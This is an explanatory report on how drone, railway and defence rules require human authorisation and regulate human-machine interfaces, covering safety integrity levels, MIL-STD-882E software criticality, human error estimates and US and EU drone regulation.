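# Human authorisation and human-machine interaction rules in drones, rail and defence

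## What does it mean for a rule to require human authorisation?

A rule requires human authorisation when a specified action may not, or cannot, take place unless an identified person approves it. Aviation regulators, railways and armed forces include this requirement in their rules for machines that can act alone and for machines that can do great damage if one person makes a mistake. They also regulate human-machine interaction, which covers the controls, displays and alarms people use to command a machine and learn what it is doing.

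Drone flights, train movements and missile launches can all require human authorisation, but people give it at very different times. If a delivery drone is to fly to an address that its remote pilot (the person responsible for the flight) cannot see, the aviation regulator must approve the operation well before the day of the flight, though the drone itself may have nothing to stop a company that never applied. If a train is to pass a signal at danger (one that shows stop), the signaller authorises the driver while the train stands at the signal, and on many lines equipment will brake a train that passes without authorisation. If a warship launches a missile at an approaching aircraft, defence officials may have approved the missile's design years earlier, and whether a sailor then picks the particular target depends on the kind of weapon.

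### Approval, standing permission and release

"Authorisation" covers three kinds of decision. Approval is a decision about a system or a type of operation before anyone uses it. Standing permission lets a person or a machine act within stated limits without asking each time. Release is a decision about one action at one time and place.

In drone delivery, the regulator's role is to approve operations. US companies that fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS, out of the crew's view) have relied on waivers that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants case by case. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the FAA's proposal to replace these waivers with a routine pathway named Part 108. Under the proposal, a company would obtain either an operating permit, for lower-risk work such as package delivery, or an operating certificate, for larger or riskier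 operations that the FAA would examine more closely, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. The permit would be a standing permission, and the company would still decide when to release each drone. *New FAA Regulations*, a guide from the training vendor Drone U, describes an operations supervisor with final authority over the fleet and a flight coordinator with tactical oversight.

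Railways use different types of signal to separate standing permission from release. In Sydney, a driver who meets a "permissive" signal at stop may pass it after a wait if they judge it safe, but passing an "absolute" signal at stop requires the signaller's authority every time. Sydney Trains' *NSG 608 Passing signals at STOP* (2022) requires the signaller to get whatever information is available about the track ahead before giving that authority. Approval comes at an earlier stage. In the United States, for example, the Federal Railroad Administration must approve the automatic braking systems that back up the driver.

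The scope of an authorisation can change for convenience. RSSB's *GERT8000-S5 Iss 9*, a superseded module of the British railway Rule Book, introduced a single authorisation for a driver to pass two successive signals held at danger by the same fault, instead of one for each. RSSB, the industry's safety and standards body, expected the change to save time.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs the missile. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review. For example, a crew may switch on a system that defends their ship against a saturation attack, which has too many incoming threats to handle one by one. The system then selects and engages those threats while the crew supervise. Switching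 it on gives it standing permission to engage within a limited area and time. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the release is the operator's selection of an individual target or a specific group of targets.

A human may therefore have authorised an action in one sense but not in another, and each kind of decision can fail for a different reason. Approval depends on how well the testers guessed the conditions the machine will meet. A standing permission depends on how well someone set its limits. Release depends on one person's judgment in the moment, based on whatever that person can see.

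### What happens if nobody answers

A rule requires authorisation, rather than a weaker form of control, if the action does not happen when the person does nothing. The EU's common operating rules for railways, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database, work this way. A train needs an authority to move before it starts, and a driver who has not received one at the expected time must contact the signaller and stay put. If on-board equipment fails in a way that affects running, the driver may not start or resume the journey until the signaller gives permission. The rules also cover cases where the signaller withholds it.

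A veto reverses the default, so an action proposed by the machine or a colleague goes ahead unless somebody refuses in time. Supervision is looser still. A person watches a machine that acts by itself and can intervene or stop it, perhaps only after it has started acting. The Department of Defense describes an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This lets operators cut an attack short, but does not necessarily let them refuse each shot.

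If the person doesn't respond, an authorisation rule blocks the proposed action and a veto rule lets it proceed, so the better rule is the one that does less harm in that case. Suppose that the person is distracted, overloaded or cut off with probability q, and otherwise decides correctly. Let w be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, H the harm from taking a wrong action, and D the harm from missing a right one. The average harm from a missing response is then q(1 − w)D under an authorisation rule and qwH under a veto rule, so authorisation is better when wH is larger than (1 − w)D. A train waiting at a red signal loses some minutes, while a train that wrongly passes one may hit another train, so H is much larger than D and railways require authorisation. For a ship under missile attack, D may be the loss of the ship. This comparison assumes that the person checks the action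 before approving it. If they approve without looking, an authorisation rule protects no better than a veto.

Regulators also allow less human supervision during a flight when they require more approval before it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes automatic drones, which fly routes that the operator set beforehand, from autonomous ones, which can complete a safe flight without a pilot's intervention. With an automatic drone, the remote pilot must be able to take over when something unforeseen happens. According to EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), autonomous drones are not allowed in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation, because the drones need more verification than that category provides for. They are allowed in the "specific" and "certified" categories, where authorities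 check more in advance.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much public discussion reduces all this to three phrases. A human "in the loop" has to act before the machine does. A human "on the loop" watches the machine and can stop it. When the human is "out of the loop", the machine acts without that prior action or supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones, and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones.

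The loop terms only partly match the Pentagon's own definitions, which don't mention a loop and count operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. The primer treats the two as separate categories. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the national security law site Just Security, says people routinely conflate the more specific terms as well.

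A larger problem is that the labels record where a person is placed in the process but not what that person can do there. They omit, for example, when the person decides. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, and therefore "in the loop", although it homes in on its target by itself after launch. The crew rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. The crew do choose the targets, but they choose before launch, and the situation may change during the flight. One decision can also cover several targets, since a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific target group, though a model of tank does not.

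Rules also differ in what they require a person to find out before authorising something. The Sydney signaller has to find out what can be known about the line ahead. Under a rule without that duty, a signaller could know nothing about the line and still be just as much "in the loop".

A rule that requires only "a human in the loop" does not settle who has to agree to an action. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike as the work of three to six people, including a pilot, an operator watching sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander. All of them are in the loop in some sense, but in this description only the commander decides whether to strike. The useful questions about any such rule are who decides, how much time and information they have, and whether their refusal would stop the action.

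### Interlocks, safe states and interfaces

People can still do what a written rule forbids. On Britain's main lines, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes trains that pass certain signals at danger. *Safety strategy chapter 11 signalling* (2025), from the British rail regulator ORR, warns of drivers who "reset and go", meaning that they reset the equipment and carry on without the signaller's authority. The latest TPWS equipment reduces this risk.

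An interlock makes an action physically or logically impossible until set conditions are met. The US signalling regulations in eCFR's *Part 236* (2026) contain an example for hand-operated track switches, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. Where such a switch has a lock and circuit controller for trains approaching the point of divergence, the railroad must maintain it so that the lock cannot engage while the movable rail is a quarter of an inch or more out of place. This prevents a worker from locking the switch in that position, even if the worker is sure it is closed.

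A safe state is the condition a system falls into when something breaks. For most signalling circuits that affect safety, Part 236 prescribes the "closed circuit principle", under which a signal can show proceed only while current flows. In a track circuit, the current runs through the rails and holds a relay in position. A train's wheels and axles join the two rails and divert the current, a broken rail interrupts it, and a power failure cuts it off. In each case the relay drops and the signal goes to its most restrictive indication, without anyone having to notice the train or the fault. Rust, sand or grease can keep the wheels from making electrical contact with the rails, and railroads that know of such conditions must protect trains by other means.

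Stopping is a natural safe state for a train, but much less so for a drone in the air, which has to come down somewhere. With weapons, holding fire can also lead to deaths. If an autonomous weapon cannot complete an engagement within the area, time and other limits that its commanders intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. But the Pentagon adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". How far engineers may rely on a person instead of a mechanism depends partly on the safety integrity level, which grades from 1 to 4 how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously.

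The human-machine interface (HMI) consists of the controls, displays and alarms through which a person and a machine interact. It determines whether an authorisation is informed. On trains with the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sends permission to move directly to the cab, the message "odometer impaired" warns the driver that the train's measurement of distance has degraded. The driver must then report to the signaller and wait for permission before starting or resuming the journey. For weapons, the Department of Defense wants trained operators to be able to tell which actions they must take and which the system will perform, to see the system's status, and to have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

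These rules restrict people as well as machines. US railroads must generally install positive train control where trains may run at 80 miles an hour or more, and it enforces limits on the train whatever the driver does. A European driver stopped by an emergency call may not restart without the signaller's authorisation. RSSB's *GERT8000-S5 Iss 13*, the current British module on passing signals at danger, lets signallers move a train past a main signal to a more convenient location only if the special instructions for that signal box permit it. A US combatant commander needs specific approval from senior officials to use an autonomous weapon in any way that is not exempt from senior review.

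### What makes a rule binding

Some of these texts carry penalties and others are advice, and the difference decides what happens when somebody ignores them.

A legislature passes a statute but often leaves the content of the rules to an agency. In section 930 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, for example, Congress ordered the FAA to propose a rule for BVLOS flights and to issue the final version within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, which makes the deadline 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under White House review on 3 December. The statute requires the FAA to act, but drone companies cannot yet obtain a Part 108 permit.

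A regulation is law that an agency makes under such powers. Part 236 applies to railroads and their suppliers, contractors and employees. Violations bring civil penalties, though individuals pay only for wilful violations. Each day a violation continues counts as a separate offence.

Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's own staff and forces, and the executive can rewrite it without new legislation. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary objecting to any revision that curtails the human judgment of commanders and operators over force (Gallego, 2026), but a senator's letter cannot block a revision. No reissued text had become public by early December. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has responded with statutes that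 require the department to notify it of changes and waivers but do not allow it to veto them.

Technical specifications are often voluntary until a law cites them. The EU railway rules set out when drivers change radio networks at a trackside marker board, and they make the European standard EN 16494 obligatory for the board's dimensions and layout. The Pentagon's directive also makes Military Standard 882E, on system safety, obligatory. After Brexit, Britain took over most of the EU operating rules in a notice, the *Operation and Traffic Management NTSN* (2025). Its technical annex does not bind everyone, so operators have to read the opening articles to find out whether they are legally required to apply it.

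A voluntary standard without such a citation is not binding by itself. For example, IEC 61508, the general international standard on the safety of electronic control systems, has no such citation, but a customer can make it compulsory by contract.

An accepted means of compliance lies between the two. The regulator states the result it wants and accepts a particular method, often an industry standard, for showing that a manufacturer has achieved it. Part 108 would rely on this approach for drones, and the law firm briefing *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (DLA Piper, 2025) encourages manufacturers to prepare to align their design, production and documentation with what the FAA accepts. A manufacturer can usually propose another method but must persuade the regulator that it works.

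## How do safety engineers decide how much to rely on a person?

A manufacturer that has to persuade a regulator usually follows a procedure that is broadly the same for railways and armed forces. Its engineers list the ways the system could hurt people, rate how bad and how likely each one is, and set a tolerable failure rate. They then assign the job of preventing each accident to hardware, software or a person, and write up the argument that the result is safe enough. The tolerable failure rate often rules out relying on a person, because people make mistakes far more often than is acceptable for the most dangerous functions.

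### From hazard to safety case

European railways take the procedure from a standard called EN 50126. Its second part, iTeh Standards' *EN 50126-2* (2017), gives the example of a train that passes a signal at danger and enters another train's route. This is the hazard, a condition that could lead to an accident, in this case a collision. Engineers first look for hazards at the boundary of the system, without looking inside it, and then trace the causes inwards. In this example, the train took too long to stop because the driver braked late or not at all.

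To find hazards, analysts work through checklists and past experience, then try to deduce what else could go wrong, for instance in structured "what-if" sessions. They record the results in a hazard log. EN 50129, the companion standard for signalling electronics, warns that a list of hundreds of hazards suggests a badly run study, except on large undertakings (NEN, 2018).

The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has more concrete tables for rating severity and likelihood. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. The milder categories, in descending order, are critical, marginal and negligible. Likelihood runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, and a matrix gives the risk level for each pair of ratings.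 A catastrophic mishap with a "remote" likelihood is a Serious risk, and even an improbable one is a Medium risk. Analysts may rate a hazard as eliminated only when the mishap can no longer happen, and no amount of training or warning is enough for that rating.

Railway engineers then decide how much risk to tolerate. They may follow an accepted code of practice, match a comparable system already in service, or estimate the risk explicitly. Where they can, they express the limit as a tolerable hazard rate, the maximum hourly rate at which the hazard may occur. The standards leave the question of how much risk a society should accept to national and international law.

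Next, engineers assign the safety function. In the signal example, the driver is supposed to brake, and separate equipment orders an emergency brake if the driver does not. The same reasoning can apply when software drives the train. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), a study of automatic train operation by the EU's rail research partnership, found that failures of the driving functions could kill many people. It still counted the independent train protection system, which prevents overspeeding, as a barrier when working out how reliable those functions had to be. An independent machine can therefore reduce how reliable the driver, whether human or software, needs to be.

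*MIL-STD-882E* ranks ways of reducing risk by how well they work. Designers should eliminate the hazard if they can, and otherwise alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe. If neither is feasible, they should add engineered features or, failing that, warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone against catastrophic or critical hazards. A written rule that an operator must approve an action, with nothing to enforce it, is a procedure and so ranks last. An interlock that blocks the action until the operator approves is an engineered feature and ranks higher, though it does not ensure that the operator approves for good reasons.

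The last step is the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under EN 50126-2, it contains a definition of the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, any related safety cases, and a conclusion. If the project requires an independent assessment, the assessor examines the safety case before anyone accepts the system.

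EN 50126-2 puts human operators outside the "technical system" that the supplier must show to be safe, but the design of the interface, including how operators are likely to behave, is inside it. A supplier that depends on an operator's action has to state this as a condition of use. For example, a signalling supplier might assume that a signaller will confirm by radio that a train is complete before clearing the route behind it. The railway that buys the equipment takes on that assumption, and the safety case holds only while its signallers make the call.

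### What a safety integrity level promises

EN 50126 covers the whole railway system, EN 50129 covers safety-related signalling electronics and the evidence for accepting them, and EN 50716 covers software in signalling and on trains. None of them is law by itself, but according to iTeh Standards, the EU's Official Journal cited EN 50126-2 under the rail interoperability directive in April 2026. Products that conform to a standard cited under the directive are presumed to meet its corresponding essential requirements.

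All three standards have changed recently. Both parts of EN 50126 have amendments dated 2024, according to the references in ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026), the Slovak edition of EN 50129. *EN 50716* (2023), from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, replaced two older software standards. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw anything that conflicted with it. A draft amendment, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), would clarify its provisions on machine learning without changing the technical requirements. A new edition of EN 50129 appeared in May 2026. In Britain, BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026) will coexist with the 2018 edition until 31 May 2029. The foreword's list of significant changes includes testing, software tools and cybersecurity, but not the rates for safety integrity levels.

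In the 2018 edition, those rates apply to each safety function. Engineers divide the tolerable hazard rate among the functions that guard against the hazard to get a tolerable failure rate for each, then read the SIL from the table. When a single function causes the hazard, the two rates are the same.

| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |
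| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |

A hundred million hours is more than 11,000 years. Engineers can still estimate such rates for hardware, because components fail at random and records show how often. Software faults are systematic, meaning they are in the program from the time it is written and cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise. EN 50129 holds that quantifying systematic failures is not feasible, so each SIL combines a numerical target for random failures with required methods for avoiding systematic ones. A supplier must meet the target and use the methods to achieve the SIL.

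The methods don't guarantee success either. According to the introduction to EN 50716, nobody yet knows how to prove that a safety-related program of any real complexity is free of faults. The standard has five levels, SIL 1 to 4 and a lower one called Basic Integrity, but it requires the same techniques for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the same techniques for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

EN 50126-2 prohibits allocating a safety integrity level (SIL) to a function that is not electronic, so a signaller cannot have one. A safety requirement can still involve people, for example by calling for trained drivers to control human error, but such a requirement is qualitative and has no certified failure rate. Drone regulators in Europe and the UK instead grade safety measures by "robustness", which combines how much safety a measure provides with how good the evidence for it is.

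### How the US military classifies software

*MIL-STD-882E* dates from 2012, and its current version is a September 2023 revision, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). This version requires programmes to assess hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons as part of the ordinary process, according to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* on AcqNotes, a US defence procurement reference site. A successor, 882F, has been under discussion. In a Pentagon presentation also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They said the Air Force would prepare 882F if a working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it.

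Under the standard, engineers classify each software function by how much control it has, rather than giving it a failure rate. They combine this category with the severity of the mishap to get a criticality index, which sets the minimum analysis and testing tasks, as the software testing company LDRA explains. For fault trees, which show how failures could combine to cause an accident, the Pentagon's software safety handbook sets the probability of a software error to 1 unless analysis or assurance supports a lower figure. Conference slides published by NDIA, the US defence industry association, quote this rule.

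There are five control categories. An NDIA tutorial summarises the first four. "Autonomous" software controls hardware with no possibility of planned, safe detection and intervention if it goes wrong. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in. "Redundant fault tolerant" software issues commands that some other "control entity", such as a person, must complete. "Influential" software produces information that an operator uses in making decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap. The fifth category is for software with no bearing on safety. In the matrix, 1 is the most demanding index:

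| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a missile could launch while a sailor is working on the launcher. The sailor could die, so the hazard is catastrophic and only the first column of indices applies. If the software can fire the missile and nothing can intervene, the software is in category 1 and has an index of 1. The programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.

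Suppose that the software prepares the launch and a person has to complete the command. The software could then fall into category 3, with an index of 2, and the programme could leave out the analysis of the code. A fire button alone is not enough to qualify, because the full definition, which another NDIA document reproduces, also requires redundant, independent fault-tolerant mechanisms for each hazardous condition. It assumes that the crew have more than one source of safety information and that something can respond in time. If the operator's only information about the launcher comes from the software that prepares the launch, those conditions are not met, and the software belongs in category 1 or 2, both of which give it an index of 1.

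Finally, suppose that the software only informs, for example by showing a log of launcher maintenance that the crew consult alongside their own checks. This puts it in category 4, with an index of 3. The programme must still analyse the requirements and architecture and do in-depth safety testing, but it need not analyse the design or the code. The category depends on what the information is for. If the software raises an alarm and the crew must react at once to stop a launch, it counts as semi-autonomous, and the index goes back to 1.

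If a programme does not finish the tasks for its index, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2 or Medium for index 3. The programme's manager then decides what to do. The standard also requires a representative of the eventual users to agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

### How often do people get it wrong?

A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Organisations rarely have good counts for the specific task being assessed, so analysts usually start from a generic figure and adjust it for the circumstances.

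HEART, a method that the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s, estimates the probability that a person will make an error in a task. The analyst first picks the generic task that fits best. For a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill, the nominal error probability is 0.02. The analyst then lists the conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier, and judges how much of each effect applies. Too little time to notice and correct errors can multiply the probability by up to 11. If the analyst thinks 40% of this effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the estimate becomes 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Another analyst who judged the share to be 10% would get 0.04 for the same task.

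Checking someone else's work is especially error-prone. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives a basic probability of 0.1, or one in ten, that a checker reviewing routine work with written materials will miss an error.

Engineers are reluctant to rely heavily on people mostly because of these figures. In HEART, even a completely familiar, well-designed and highly practised task, with time to correct mistakes, has a nominal error probability of 0.0004. If a person does that task once an hour and each error is dangerous, the failure rate is 40,000 times the upper limit for SIL 4. The estimates are also rough, and they get worse under time pressure, which is often when an operator's decision matters most. Engineers can test a relay in the conditions it will face, but they can't easily do the same with a tired operator.

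### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A program recommends actions and is wrong once in 1,000 cases. A person reviews every recommendation and misses one wrong one in ten. If the two errors are independent, a wrong action gets through in

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 of cases.

This is a probability per case, while a SIL is a rate per hour, and an annex to EN 50126-2 lists mixing the two as a common mistake. To compare them, we need to know how often cases arise. At one case an hour, with every wrong action dangerous, the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 4 and ten times the upper limit for SIL 1. To get under the SIL 4 limit, either cases would have to arise less than once in 10,000 hours (about 14 months), or the program would have to improve. At one case an hour, it would have to be wrong less than once in 10 million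 cases, because the reviewer reduces the failure rate only by a factor of ten.

Even the figure of one in 1,000 needs evidence. Without evidence, the Pentagon handbook's convention would set the program's error probability to 1, which would mean one wrong action in every ten cases.

Multiplying is also valid only if the reviewer is just as likely to catch a wrong recommendation as the one-in-ten figure suggests, whatever caused it. Suppose that some of the wrong recommendations come from a false sensor reading, and that the reviewer's display shows the same reading. The recommendation then looks right, and the reviewer approves it. If a share s of the wrong recommendations arise in this way, the fraction of cases in which a wrong action gets through is

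1/1,000 × [s + (1 − s) × 1/10].

When s is zero, the formula gives the original one in 10,000. When s is one half, it gives 5.5 in 10,000, and the reviewer stops fewer than half of the errors. Swain and Guttmann's handbook has the same formula for this case, which it calls high dependence between one person's error and the next. When s is 1, the reviewer stops none of the errors.

The problem grows as the program improves. Suppose its developers cut its own errors to one in 10 million cases, and the reviewer still misses one in ten of those. Multiplying these rates gives 10⁻⁸ failures per case. But if the shared display is false once in 100,000 cases, and each time leads both the program and the reviewer to the same wrong answer, wrong actions get through about 1,000 times as often as the multiplication suggests. Almost all failures then come from the display, so further work on the program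 will barely reduce the failure rate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can raise the reviewer's miss rate even when the display is correct.

EN 50129 addresses the equivalent problem between machines. It lets engineers multiply the failure rates of two functions only if analysis shows that the functions share no hazardous cause of failure, that each could prevent the hazard alone, and that neither relies on the other's output. If one function feeds another, as when an interlocking sends a second system data on which tracks are occupied, engineers must add the failure rates. A reviewer whose only information comes from a machine's display depends on that machine in much the same way as the second system depends on the interlocking.

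Undetected failures weaken a double check as well. EN 50129 gives the example of two identical, independent units that each fail once in 10,000 hours on average. If the system detects a failed unit and makes it safe within an hour, the pair fails dangerously about twice in 100 million hours. If the fault goes undetected until a maintenance visit after 1,000 hours, the pair is only roughly ten times better than a single unit. Failures are harder to detect in human reviewers than in hardware, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading produces the same record as a careful one until a recommendation is wrong.

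### Can a human check replace software assurance?

Under the military matrix, adding a person to a catastrophic function can move the software from index 1 to index 2, which requires less analysis. Because analysing code is expensive, a contractor might add a confirmation step mainly to avoid that work. The operator would then be checking software that had received less scrutiny, and would probably take the blame when a fault got through.

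Category 3 requires independent mechanisms as well as a person, and *MIL-STD-882E* discourages relying on procedures and training alone for the worst hazards. The railway rules are stricter. When two independent functions share a target, each can have a lower SIL, but the work before the split, such as the risk analysis and requirements, must still meet the SIL of the original hazard, as must the integration and validation afterwards. This stops a supplier from using the split to justify a careless specification, which could introduce the same error into both functions.

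The reply holds only if the classification is right, however. Somebody has to decide whether an operator's information is independent and whether there is time to use it, and a contractor under cost pressure has a reason to say yes. An assessor can test that answer by asking where each item on the operator's screen comes from, but not by merely confirming that the design includes an operator.

On the railway, relying on a human reviewer may bring little gain. If an assessor accepted the reviewer as fully independent and gave credit for catching nine errors in ten, the software's target would ease by a factor of ten, from SIL 4 to SIL 3. EN 50716 requires the same software techniques for both levels.

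## Who must be in command of a drone, and when may one fly without a pilot?

US rules for small drones rely much more on a person than the railway standards do. Under Part 107, the FAA's main rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), a certificated pilot must be in command of every flight, however much of the flying the software does. EU law lets a drone fly with nobody able to intervene only with an authority's prior approval. The Part 108 proposal would remove the pilot from routine US flights beyond visual line of sight and make a company responsible instead.

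### The remote pilot in command

Under eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), each flight needs a designated "remote pilot in command", who is directly responsible for the drone and has final authority over its operation. Before take-off, this pilot must check that the drone is fit to fly and assess the weather, the airspace and the people nearby. The pilot must ensure that the drone would not unduly endanger anyone if it went out of control for any reason. In an emergency, the pilot may break any rule in Part 107 as far as necessary, but must report doing so in writing if the FAA asks.

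The pilot doesn't have to hold the controls. Someone without a certificate may fly under direct supervision, as long as the pilot can take over immediately. Software may also fly the drone, but the pilot must be able to direct the drone to keep it within the rules. Even a fully preprogrammed flight needs a command link, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. Without it, the pilot could not take direct command to avoid a collision or give way to another aircraft.

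A pilot may command only one drone at a time. The pilot, and anyone else at the controls, must be able to see it throughout the flight with no aid except glasses or contact lenses. They must be able to see it well enough to tell where it is, which way it is heading and whether it endangers anyone, and they must be able to watch for other aircraft. A visual observer can do the watching while the pilot looks at a screen, but the drone must still be close enough for the pilot to see.

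The FAA can waive the one-drone and line-of-sight rules if it finds that the operation would still be safe. The applicant has to fully describe and justify the operation, and the FAA can attach conditions. DroneLife (2025), an industry news site, reported that a waiver for company-wide operations had to be in the name of one person, who took on the liability.

Part 107 lists every rule that the FAA may waive. The list includes the rules on flying over people and giving way to other aircraft, but not the requirements that the pilot hold a certificate, have final authority and be able to direct the drone. A waiver could therefore let one pilot command twenty drones out of sight, but could not remove the requirement for a pilot.

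The FAA does not waive the line-of-sight rule for drones carrying other people's property for payment. Delivery businesses instead fly under Part 135, the rules for small commercial air carriers, as the drone news site DroneXL (2025) explains in a guide to the proposal.

### Autonomous and automatic flight in Europe

International aviation law also presumes that aircraft have pilots. Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention forbids pilotless aircraft from flying over a country without that country's special authorisation. In a 2011 circular, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that the convention created, expected remotely piloted aircraft to join international air traffic in the foreseeable future, but not autonomous aircraft, which do not let a pilot intervene. Countries can still make their own rules for flights within their borders, and EU rules allow for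 autonomous flights.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sorts drone flights into three categories by risk:

| Category | Flights | Needed beforehand | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Under 25 kg, normally within the pilot's sight and 120 metres of the ground, not over crowds | No authorisation or declaration | Not allowed |
| Specific | Flights that break any condition of the open category | Usually an operational authorisation | Allowed if the authority accepts the risk |
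| Certified | The riskiest flights, such as those carrying people | Certification of the drone and the operator, and a pilot's licence where applicable | Allowed, subject to certification |

The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The definition depends on whether the pilot can intervene, not on how sophisticated the software is. A drone that plans its own way around a storm is not operating autonomously if its pilot can order it to land, but a much simpler drone is operating autonomously if it follows a fixed line and cannot receive commands. EASA's public explanation is looser than the legal text, describing an autonomous drone as one able to complete a safe flight by itself.

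All three categories allow automatic flight, in which the pilot can still step in. If the radio link fails during a flight and the drone flies itself home, the pilot can no longer intervene, but EASA's guidance does not count this as an autonomous operation. If it did, a lost link could make almost any drone flight autonomous, and therefore illegal in the open category.

The ban in the open category fits the regulation's definition of visual line of sight. The pilot must see the drone well enough to control its flight path and avoid collisions, which is impossible if the pilot cannot intervene. In the specific category, the regulation's annex requires the operator to designate a remote pilot for each flight. Autonomous operations may go ahead without one, but the operator must make sure that somebody or something properly covers the pilot's responsibilities and tasks.

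### What an operational authorisation approves

To get an operational authorisation, the operator first writes a risk assessment. It describes the flights, the area and the people below, and identifies the risks on the ground and in the air. It also proposes measures to reduce them, such as restricting the area or the hours of flying. The target is safety equivalent to that of crewed aviation. Operators usually follow SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), a method that also sets objectives for the pilot's controls and displays.

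The national authority issues the authorisation if it considers the measures adequate. The authorisation covers one operation, or several specified by time, place or both, and includes a precise list of the measures. It is usually a standing permission, but it does not cover a flight that skips one of the listed measures. The authority also sets the competence it expects of the remote pilot, which must include managing the drone's automation, handling workload and making decisions.

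Operators can skip this step for standard scenarios, which are a few types of flight that the EU has already analysed. They only have to declare that they will apply the prescribed measures. A company can also apply to the authority for a light UAS (unmanned aircraft system) operator certificate. If the certificate includes the appropriate privileges, the company can approve its own new operations without an authorisation or a declaration.

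### The US proposal to replace the pilot with a company

The American proposal goes further in the same direction. The FAA (2025) intends it to provide a "predictable and clear pathway" for routine, large-scale flights at low altitude beyond visual line of sight. In the preamble, which DroneXL quotes, the agency argues that the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous, and that the industry now relies more on technology than on human intervention to fly safely. One reason it gives is that a drone has no responsible person aboard, but this is weak by itself because drones flown under Part 107 also carry nobody and still need a pilot.

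The comparison with Part 107 is more persuasive. The FAA considers most Part 107 operators hobbyists and individuals who fly largely by hand and may not know the airspace rules, so it tests each pilot's knowledge. It expects Part 108 drones to be heavier, more varied and more autonomous, and proposes to transfer most of the pilot's functions to technology. Under its "corporate responsibility model", the company would have to meet the requirements for safe operation and ensure that its staff were qualified.

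The company would appoint an operations supervisor with final authority over the safety and security of all its drones, and would judge whether this person had enough training, experience or expertise. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary, but only with simple commands, because the proposal bans manual control. The coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the make and model in the previous 12 months. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, but both would undergo government security checks and follow limits on working hours, including a maximum 14-hour day.

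Summaries of the proposal differ on whether every flight would need a flight coordinator. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists both positions as requirements. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, a law firm briefing (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), also describes both people as overseeing each operation. According to DroneXL, however, the company would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one. DroneXL's guide is much more detailed, so the shorter summaries probably omit this exception.

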